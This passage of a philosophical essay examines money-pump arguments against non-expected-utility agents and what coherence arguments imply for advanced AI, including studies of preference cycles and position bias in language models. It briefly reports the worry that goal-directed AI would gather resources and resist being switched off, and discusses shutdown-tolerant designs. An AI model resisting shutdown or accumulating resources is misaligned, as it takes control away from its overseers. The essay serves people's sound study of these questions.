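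Gustafsson instead assumes a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Once the gambler has traded A away, the fact that he once had it should not affect his later choices. Gustafsson applies this even to the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump, when the gambler still has A but knows he won't keep it. On this view, the gambler should already regard A as lost.

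This is harder to accept if regret is a feeling. Halpern and Leung point out that someone considering a new job may compare it with what a career they gave up years ago would have offered. A gambler who will keep feeling the loss of A can reject Gustafsson's principle, or keep it and count the feeling as part of the outcome.

### Sticking to a plan

The gambler could also resolve at the start to refuse every offer. Resolute choice means carrying out an earlier plan even when one's present preferences favour abandoning it. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute gambler turns down A minus 2, B and C, and keeps A without paying. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how someone might do this and rejects all of them as answers to the money-pump argument.

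On the most direct account, the gambler reaches the third offer, prefers C to A, and refuses C anyway. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to act against a preference that already takes account of everything one cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier defended such choices by arguing that following the plan leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that by the third offer the gambler has already adopted the plan, so he is choosing only between A and C, and he prefers C.

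Adopting the plan might change the gambler's preferences so that he no longer wants C, but then he escapes the pump by giving up the cycle, as the argument was meant to show he should. Or it might make him unable to accept later offers, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Gustafsson objects that binding oneself or changing one's preferences is an option the original problem didn't include. Even if it is available, it might have a cost, and if that is high enough the gambler will pay the trader instead.

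Other accounts give the gambler an extra desire, either to keep to his plans or not to be pumped. This changes what he cares about, so his options at the third offer become "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having broken it". Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, because the reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past seems to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing. Once Abigail has won the toss, the mother wants Abigail to have the treat and doesn't want to toss again. Gustafsson agrees that her preference is rational, but argues that this is because Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly.

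On the mildest account, the gambler should keep to his plan unless he prefers to leave it. This rule can protect agents who can't compare their options, but it doesn't protect the gambler, because he prefers C to A.

Gustafsson's case is strongest against a gambler who changes his preferences, because that gambler concedes the point, and weaker against one who simply refuses C. The objection to the second gambler assumes that we should judge each choice by the preferences the agent has when making it, but defenders of resolute choice think we should judge the plan as a whole. By that standard, refusing everything is better than paying 2 for A in every state.

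### Safe without being consistent

An agent that refuses every trade is safe from money pumps, but it also misses every good trade. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement, which they call maximal opportunism, so that an agent can't be safe simply by opting out. They prove that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

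An agent can be safe from money pumps and still have cyclic preferences. Suppose the gambler follows his usual preferences, except that he never ends up with something that pays less in every state than something he could have had. When he is offered the original three swaps one at a time, at 2 each, he accepts C and then B. He refuses to go back to A, because he would then have A minus 6, which pays less in every state than the A he started with. He ends up with B minus 4, which he likes less than A, but he hasn't paid for something he could have kept for free. His choices between pairs still form a cycle. They also depend on his history, because he would have swapped B minus 4 for A minus 6 if he had never held A.

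Cubitt and Sugden also identified two conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, ensure that an agent's choices follow a single ordering and obey the sure-thing principle. The threat of exploitation alone doesn't establish these forms of consistency, so anyone arguing from money pumps to expected utility must also defend conditions on how choices at different points fit together, such as Gustafsson's principle about reachable options.

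### A ticket for the unbeaten mixture

Suppose the gambler already holds the unbeaten mixture from Fishburn's theory, a ticket that gives him A, B or C with probability one third each. The trader tells him that after the draw, but before anyone knows the state, he can swap the act he drew for the one he prefers to it, for a fee of 2. The trader also offers to go away now for a fee of 1.

Whatever he draws, he will accept the swap, by the usual margin of 36. So if he refuses to pay now, he will end up with a one-third chance each of A, B and C, minus 2. He prefers the same mixture minus 1, so he pays the trader to leave. Yet he could have kept the original ticket for free by refusing both offers. Gustafsson designed this pump to exploit agents that use self-regulation. Self-regulation gives no guidance here, because the agent would not have chosen, from the full list, either of the results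 he now expects.

The argument assumes that the gambler compares the two tickets as lotteries, as in Fishburn's theory. If he compares them draw by draw, he wants to swap from the start, and he loses 2 instead of 1.

### News that reverses a preference

An agent may also be exploitable because it can predict that news will change its mind. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show this for people who prefer bets with known odds. Suppose someone would rather bet that a fair coin lands heads than that extraterrestrial life exists, and would also rather bet that the coin lands tails than that such life doesn't exist. She is about to learn only whether "heads" and "there is life" have the same truth value.

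If the outcomes match (heads and life, or tails and no life), a bet on heads pays the same as a bet on life, and a bet on tails pays the same as a bet against life. If they don't match, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet against life, and a bet on tails pays the same as a bet on life. Suppose that on hearing they don't match, she would like the bet on life at least as much as the bet on heads. Then she will like it at least as much whatever she hears, although she now prefers the bet on heads. If she would instead prefer the bet on heads, then she will like the bet against life at least as much as the bet on tails whatever she hears, although she now prefers the bet on tails. Either way, she knows that one of her preferences will disappear or reverse. Elga and Gustafsson argue that such an agent can be money-pumped, and their argument doesn't assume that she trusts her own reasoning after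 a mistake.

News can't do this to the gambler's preference between two acts. His score is a sum over states, so if it turned against an act both when some event happened and when it didn't, the total would have been against that act already. The smooth version of salience theory has the same protection, but the version with ranks doesn't. Take these two acts, with equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
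|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 13 | 0 | 40 |
| Second act | 0 | 2 | 60 |

For the local thinker, state 1 is the most salient and state 3 the least. At δ = 0.7 the comparison comes to 13 − 0.7 × 2 − 0.49 × 20 = 1.8, so she prefers the first act. If she learns that state 2 has occurred, she prefers the second act, which pays 2 while the first pays nothing. If she learns that state 2 hasn't occurred, state 3 becomes the second most salient, the comparison becomes 13 − 0.7 × 20 = −1, and she again prefers the second act.

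A trader can therefore offer to let her swap the first act for the second after she hears the news, or to withdraw that offer now for 0.50. She still prefers the first act minus 0.50 to the second, so she pays to keep the first act, which she could have kept for free by refusing both the payment and the later swap.

### Decoys, shortlists and changing rankings

A trader can exploit a shopper with menu-dependent weights by changing the display. The shopper in the relative thinking model, for example, divides each difference in an attribute by the square root of that attribute's range. She owns the basic toaster, whose quality is worth $30 to her. The better toaster's quality is worth $40 to her, so if nothing else is on display, she will pay at most $10 extra for it.

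The trader offers to upgrade her toaster for $11. As a decoy, he also offers one that is no better than the upgrade for $18. The wider range of prices makes $11 seem less, so she accepts the upgrade, since the quality counts for 3.16 and the money for 2.59. He then removes the decoy and offers her the basic toaster and $9 in exchange for the better one. His new decoy is a poor toaster, worth only $22 to her, also offered with $9. This widens the range of quality, so the loss of quality counts for only 2.36 and the money for 3.00, and she accepts the basic toaster and $9. She now has her old toaster back and is $2 poorer, and he can repeat these trades as long as he has decoys.

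If she sees the second offer coming, she will refuse the first, because the two together would cost her $2 for nothing. But the trader can still make money from her by offering, before he shows her any decoy, to leave for $0.50. She knows that if she refuses, he will display the expensive toaster and she will buy the upgrade for $11. With no decoy in sight, saving $10.50 matters slightly more to her than the extra quality, so she pays him to leave. This works only if a decoy affects her when she sees it and not when she expects it. If the expensive toaster already influenced her when he offered to leave, she would be glad to buy the upgrade and would not pay to avoid it.

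The arbitrator who works by shortlist chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If the arbitrator will pay a small fee for each preferred swap, a trader who makes the offers one at a time can collect three fees. Backward reasoning leads the arbitrator, like the gambler, to pay up front. The arbitrator can avoid this Upfront Money Pump by choosing from all the possible endings at once, because that choice is y, which is free at the second offer. But a trader who knows this can use the original series of offers, from x to z to y and back to x for a fee. The arbitrator accepts the first two swaps to get y, then faces a choice between y and x alone, and pays for x.

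An agent that switches between several transitive rankings loses money when the ranking changes between offers. For example, suppose the agent that uses each of the three colour rankings a third of the time starts with red. It accepts green for red, blue for green and red for blue with probability two thirds each, so it completes the cycle about 30% of the time. If the agent foresees the changes, a trader may be able to charge it up front. While its ranking puts red first and green last, it knows that it would probably swap red for green later, and it might pay to prevent that.

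However, Gustafsson's pumps assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, because changing one's mind isn't irrational in itself. This agent can also easily avoid being pumped by keeping one ranking until trading ends, since its preferences are then transitive throughout the trading.

### Trading against real people

Lichtenstein talked one student through a money pump, but other experimenters have traded against people's preference reversals for real money. When Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien did this in 1985, reversals stayed about as common but involved smaller sums. Chu and Chu found in 1990 that reversals became much rarer after a few such trades. Gustafsson also cites a 2016 article by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig as finding that people don't let anyone money-pump them continuously.

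Critics of money-pump arguments can take this as a sign that the threat isn't real. Gustafsson thinks it supports the arguments, because people who change their preferences after losing money have learned the arguments' lesson. But the experiments may not show a change in preferences. Most reversals seem to come from overpriced $-bets, so people may just have learned from a few losing trades to ask less for these bets.

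In a market with many traders, competition might protect people whose preferences are inconsistent. In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers whose preferences need not be coherent. He judges this economy by the opportunities people have instead of by how well it satisfies their preferences. Gustafsson grants that competition would reduce each exploiter's profit, but maintains that the people exploited would still lose their money.

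### The six models compared

| Model | Exploitable one offer at a time? | Exploitable with foresight? | What the agent gives up to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret theory | Yes | Yes, by the Upfront Money Pump | Ignoring options that are no longer available |
| Salience theory | Yes | Yes, and in the version with ranks also through news | The extra weight on salient states, which leaves an expected-utility maximizer |
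| SSB utility | Yes | Yes, even if it holds the unbeaten mixture | Swaps that it prefers once the draw is over |
| Menu-dependent weights | Yes, by alternating decoys | Yes, if decoys affect it only when it sees them | Letting the display set its weights |
| Choice by shortlist | Yes | Yes, with offers in an order that suits how it looks ahead | Acting on its choice between the last two options |
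| Several rankings in turn | Yes, if the ranking changes between offers | Sometimes | Changing its ranking while trading continues |

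## What this means for coherence arguments about AI

According to coherence arguments, capable agents will come to maximize expected utility, because an agent whose choices do not maximize it can be exploited. Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in 2007 and 2008. People who worry about advanced AI often add that an expected-utility maximizer with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and to keep anyone from switching it off.

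### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known statement of the coherence argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It begins with a money pump over pizza toppings, but much of it concerns waste that occurs without anyone exploiting the agent. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with an orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. A hospital administrator makes the same mistake if his spending doesn't fit a single price per life, because he could usually save more people with the same money.

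Yudkowsky also gives a way to take money from people who choose as Allais described. Most people take a sure $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first one preceded by a coin flip that may end the game with nothing. If a switch determines which option such a person gets, and it starts at the $1 million option, he will pay a penny before the flip to move it to the $5 million option. If the game continues after the flip, he will pay another penny to move it back.

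Someone who sees this coming won't pay the first penny. But suppose the switch starts at the $5 million option. He expects that he will pay to move it after the flip, and he doesn't want that now, so he will pay a little to have the switch locked, even though he could leave it alone for free.

An expected-utility maximizer bases both choices on whether the extra $4 million is worth at least a ninth as much as the first million. The switch can't exploit the regret-averse gambler either, because he ignores a flip that pays nothing under either setting. His preferences violate transitivity, and exploiting him takes a different trap.

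Yudkowsky grants that none of these demonstrations is a proof, and that perfect coherence is usually too expensive to compute. His prediction is about how a powerful machine will look to people. If it isn't losing things in any way they can detect, they may as well model it as having consistent utilities. In its strongest form, then, the argument goes like this:

1. An agent that we can't represent as maximizing expected utility will, in some situations, give up something it wants and get nothing in return.
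2. Such losses make an AI system less useful to its developers and worse at its own tasks. Training, competition and the system's own efforts will therefore remove them, beginning with the ones that cost most.
3. A highly capable system will therefore look to us like an expected-utility maximizer, at least roughly and in the situations it often meets.

This version doesn't require the system to calculate utilities, and it doesn't require anyone to be out to exploit it.

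### What the theorems assume

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem both connect axioms to a formula, and neither concerns losses. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument, comes closest to establishing the step. It states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that are nonzero for every possibility. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it gives an agent with cyclic preferences no reason to change them.

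That leaves money-pump arguments, which rest on further premises, such as the principle, which Gustafsson defends, that only options still available should matter. Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume it. A person may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but if she has a gap in her preferences, she may still prefer neither.

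The phone customer who overvalues whichever plan is the default has gaps of this kind. She chooses the best plan over the worst in every frame, but her choice between the middle plan and either of the others depends on the default. A seller can exploit this by first making the middle plan the default, so that she switches to it from the best plan. He then makes the worst plan the default, and she switches to that.

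Thornley proposes that an agent that has turned down an option should never later choose anything it likes less than that option. Once the customer has given up the best plan, this rule forbids her from choosing the worst one, so she stops at the middle one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Petersen with a formal version of the idea, a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

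Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against a strict preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. The regret-averse gambler's strict preferences are not transitive, and at the last offer of a money pump he strictly prefers what the rule forbids. His preferences are also complete, so the objection about completeness doesn't help him. It helps agents with incomplete preferences, which in the models here are mainly those whose ranking depends on a frame or changes over time.

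One reply to Thornley is that an agent with gaps in its preferences and a good memory will behave like an agent without gaps. After turning down the best plan, the customer sticks with the middle plan over the worst, as she would if she simply ranked it higher. Over a long enough life, her past choices might settle all her later ones. Thornley answers that an agent's choice partway through a series of offers reveals little about how it would choose between the same two options with no history. A customer who starts with the worst plan as her default will keep it when offered the middle one, and no fixed ranking of the plans produces both choices. Thornley also thinks it matters whether an agent fills its gaps in advance or only as choices come up, because gaps might help in designing systems that don't resist being shut down.

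The reply works best for an agent with one long, continuous history. A language model starts most conversations with no record of what it turned down in the others, so someone could still find the gaps by asking it the same question in many new conversations.

### Is safety worth the cost?

Adam Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), disputes the first two steps and doubts that we would learn much from the conclusion even if it held. On the first step, he points out that nobody has a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble that carried any risk of C. It will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10% or one in a billion. That may be strange, but each payment removes a risk that the agent wants removed.

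His objections to the second step matter more for the agents in the six models, because they apply even if every money pump works. An exploiter has to know the AI system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to supply the goods. Cheats usually have easier methods, such as giving false information or knowing a market better, and these work just as well on an expected-utility maximizer. The effort spent removing inconsistencies could also go into other things, such as understanding that market. Exact maximization is also computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world. Bales notes that company boards vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences, and that competition hasn't ended the practice.

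A system that designs its own successor has another reason to keep its cyclic preferences. Suppose the regret-averse gambler is a program considering whether to build a successor with transitive preferences that ranks A above C. The successor would sometimes pay to exchange C for A. The gambler prefers C, so it would see the successor as spending money to make things worse. Any transitive successor would disagree with the gambler about at least one of the three pairs.

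The point about benefits seems weaker for a deployed AI model than for a company board. Anyone with access can put thousands of questions to a model, find where its preferences are inconsistent and exploit the same inconsistency in every copy. Boards are much harder to study. Still, the drawbacks Bales describes are real, and he expects the threat of exploitation to push AI systems only toward approximating expected-utility maximizers, mostly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

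### Which way the pressure pushes

In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace lists roughly four conditions for an inconsistent system to change. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to bother with, the system must treat those losses as a reason to change, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Otherwise, someone with power over the system, such as its developers, must meet similar conditions. She concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, but that for all anyone knows it is often too weak to matter.

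The third condition is less obvious than it looks. The gambler who goes around the cycle at a fee of 2 per swap ends up with A again and 6 poorer. He could decide that the swaps were mistakes, or he could equally decide that the loss of 6 must be acceptable because it results from three swaps that he considered improvements. His preferences don't determine whether he should revise his judgment of the swaps or his judgment of the loss.

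The argument also doesn't settle what he should change into. Three rankings of A, B and C each keep two of his three preferences, and any of them would protect him from a money pump that depends on the cycle. But an expected-utility maximizer who cares only about money is indifferent among the three acts, so he would have to give up all three preferences to become one. Pressure that only removes cycles could therefore leave an agent far from maximizing expected utility.

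Grace does think the pressure has a typical direction. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on a rate of 12 than to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. It will end up with much the same aims and waste less in pursuing them. Similarly, a company that alternates among three chief executives with different plans gets less done than it would under any one of them. More coherent systems should therefore tend to be more goal-directed, in the ordinary sense of pushing steadily toward something. This tendency is plausible, but Grace does not claim to have proved it.

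### Does every agent maximize something?

Rohin Shah, whose argument AI Impacts summarizes, objects that the conclusion rules out no behaviour, because whatever a system does, some utility function ranks exactly that history of behaviour above all others. A robot that lies on the floor twitching maximizes the utility function that ranks that series of twitches highest. Bales makes the same point with an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back. These trades could still maximize a utility function if, for example, the agent likes bananas best in the middle of the day and apples best at the end.

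Defenders reply that this works only if an outcome is a complete history of the world. If outcomes are things like fruit, money or lives saved, a system can fail to maximize any utility function over them, and people can check for this by finding out what it would do in other situations. Shah largely accepts this. He claims that knowing only that a system is intelligent doesn't justify the extra assumptions about what it cares about.

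The exchange leaves the coherence argument with a choice between two ways of defining outcomes, each with a problem, much like the choice that limits on redescription raise for Maurice and Herb. If outcomes are whole histories, every agent already maximizes expected utility, so the first step is trivially true. Defining outcomes as money makes the first step a substantive claim, but an agent may then reasonably care about something the list of outcomes leaves out.

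Yudkowsky considers a case of this kind, in which a person takes the sure million because he values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky grants that the feeling has some value, but asks whether a minute of it is worth giving up a large chance of another $4 million. This is a sensible question, but it is about what is worth wanting, and we can't answer it with a theorem about coherence.

### The six models and the argument

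The models put pressure on different steps of the argument, and their agents are coherent in different senses:

| Model | Bearing on the argument | Sense in which the agent is coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Regret theory | Against step 3: a gambler can avoid every sure loss and keep his cycle | Fits a formula; maximizes expected utility only if outcomes include what he missed |
| Salience theory | Supports step 2: the extra weights serve none of her aims, so she has reason to drop them | Fits a formula |
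| SSB utility | Against step 2: training can aim at preferences that form a cycle | Fits a formula; passes two tests of consistent choice if menus include all mixtures |
| Menu-dependent weights | Against step 2, in part: reacting to a third option can pay when nobody chose it to mislead | Fits a formula on each menu |
| Choice by shortlist | Against step 2: two quick criteria may be cheaper than a full ranking | Fits a two-stage procedure |
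| Several rankings in turn | Limits step 1: the agent loses only if its ranking changes during trading | Consistent for as long as one ranking lasts |

Satisfying a weaker set of axioms doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid sure losses. Fishburn's agent obeys continuity, convexity and symmetry, but will still pay a trader to go away. An agent can also avoid sure losses without maximizing expected utility, as the gambler does when he refuses every sure loss but still has cyclic preferences.

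Yudkowsky argues that expected utility stands out because so many theorems support it, while its academic competitors have nothing comparable. But Fishburn and Lanzani proved theorems for formulas that allow cyclic preferences. Those theorems don't connect the formulas to avoiding losses, but as Thornley points out, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't do this for expected utility either.

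SSB utility raises a difficulty specific to AI. Training pushes a model toward whatever its developers reward, so the second step's assumption that training pushes toward consistency may fail. Some developers now train language models on majority preferences, and if a model learned a majority's cycle pair by pair, more training would only reinforce the cycle.

### Cycles in language models

Whether cycles disappear as AI systems improve is partly an empirical question. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. Larger models' answers formed cycles less often, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes were cyclic. A single utility function with some noise also predicted larger models' answers more accurately than smaller models' answers.

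Those models only stated preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. One experiment used questions from Quora and synthetic questions in the same style, and another used professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between the logarithm of the cycle rate and a general capability index.

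Some of this trend comes from models that favour whichever option appears first, or whichever appears second. Wang and colleagues put the two tasks in random order and counted cycles in the raw choices. A model that always took the first option would therefore choose randomly between tasks, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles. Position strongly affected some models. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two equally preferred tasks, the odds were 257 to 1 in favour of the first.

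Leaving out the models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60 on the questions (14 models). On the professional tasks it was only −0.25 (13 models), which is not distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the full sample because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair for measuring how exploitable a model is, since a trader can choose the order of his offers. The full sample is less helpful for finding out whether capable models have more consistent preferences about the tasks themselves.

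A fall in cycles can also come from stronger preferences alone. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking and picks the option it likes better with probability q in every pair. The chance that its answers to three pairs form a cycle is then

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)

This falls from 21% when q is 0.7 to just under 5% when q is 0.95. Wang and colleagues found that preferences grow stronger with capability. So the trend could appear even if training never penalized inconsistency, and it is only weak evidence for the second step of the coherence argument.

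A low rate of cycles also doesn't show that a model has one underlying ranking. Studies like *Utility Engineering* treat the remaining inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking, but that assumption failed for the smaller models that Chawla and colleagues tested.

### The order of the options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. To test transitivity, they took triples in which a model preferred the first portfolio to the second and the second to the third, and checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. They averaged over both orders of presentation to remove position bias. Eleven of the models passed at least 95.7% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku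 passed 85.7% of the time. A model answering the last question at random would have passed 50% of the time. All 12 models also preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available.

This is a fairly easy test, because any fixed trade-off between two numbers produces a transitive ranking. The same models did much worse when the portfolios stayed the same and only the presentation changed. Shown one portfolio twice, under the letters A and B, most of them had a strong preference for one of the letters. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between the original two. Buchanan and Foster score this on a scale that reaches 1 if the odds don't change:

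score = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

where D is the change in the log-odds. The lowest score was 0.122, for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. The highest was 0.920, for Llama 3.1 8B, a change of about 17%.

How exploitable a model is depends on how much a trader could gain from such a shift. Buchanan and Foster also estimated how strongly each model responds to an extra percentage point of return. Dividing D by that estimate gives a rough price for the effect, about 1.8 percentage points of expected return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. Llama has the better D score only because it responds so weakly to everything, including money, and by this measure it would be easier to exploit than Gemma.

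Language models' moral choices are less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. The examples came in six sets, from severe to mild, and each model saw every pair in both orders, which makes 60 sets of choices. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model, with reasoning turned off, so random sampling can't explain the results.

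In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles matched every choice that the model was more likely than not to make. Only 8 sets fitted one ranking when every choice had to have a probability of at least 90%, and 13 of the 60 fitted some mixture of rankings. The result of 36 is better than it sounds, because coin flips for all 21 comparisons in a set would fit a ranking only about once in 400 tries. A single cycle among the 35 possible triples is enough for a set to fail, so the 24 failures here are compatible with the low rates of cycles in other studies.

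The effect of order is harder to justify. Reversing the order of the two wrongs in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results stayed the same in only three of its six comparisons.

Most of this disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 of its sets. Four of the five models then had a transitive ranking similar to people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Averaging over orders, as Buchanan and Foster did, is a good way to find out whether a stable preference exists beneath the position bias, but a user or trader sees only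 one order at a time.

### Does training remove cycles and leave framing?

These results suggest that as language models improve, cycles become rare while the presentation of a choice continues to matter. One possible reason is that training usually rewards one answer at a time and rarely compares it with the answer the model would have given if the options had come in a different order. But training rarely compares answers across three pairs either, so on this account cycles would become rarer only as a by-product of stronger preferences. Stronger preferences would also hide the effects of presentation, because a small effect changes the choice only when two options are nearly tied.

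The evidence on whether these effects shrink is mixed. Wang and colleagues found much less position bias in models that reason before answering. Given two equally attractive pieces of professional work, a model with the average bias would choose its favoured position about 64% of the time if it reasons and 92% if it doesn't. The reasoning models were also more capable on the whole, so reasoning may not be the cause. The effects of contextual cues seem more persistent, since Sun and colleagues found that neither size nor reasoning reliably weakened them. Buchanan and Foster tested models without reasoning, as did Wasson and colleagues, and none of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

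A better test would follow one model through its training. At each stage, researchers would ask it about the same triples of options many times, in both orders and under several framings. They would count the cycles that remain when the presentation is fixed, beyond what noise or a mixture of rankings could produce. Separately, they would measure how much a change of presentation is worth in money or some other good the model trades off, because a change in choice probabilities alone may only reflect stronger preferences. If the number of excess cycles fell toward zero while the measured effect of presentation stayed level, training would be removing cycles but not framing effects.

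That still wouldn't show that exploitation was the cause. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model against a trader who profits from its cycles and another copy on similar trades without such a trader, then test both with unfamiliar goods. The method is feasible, since Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt a chosen attitude to risk and its choices closely matched the target. If the first copy also stopped responding to irrelevant options and to the order of presentation, that would support the second step of the coherence argument. If it only learned to refuse that trader's offers, it would be safer but no closer to maximizing expected utility.
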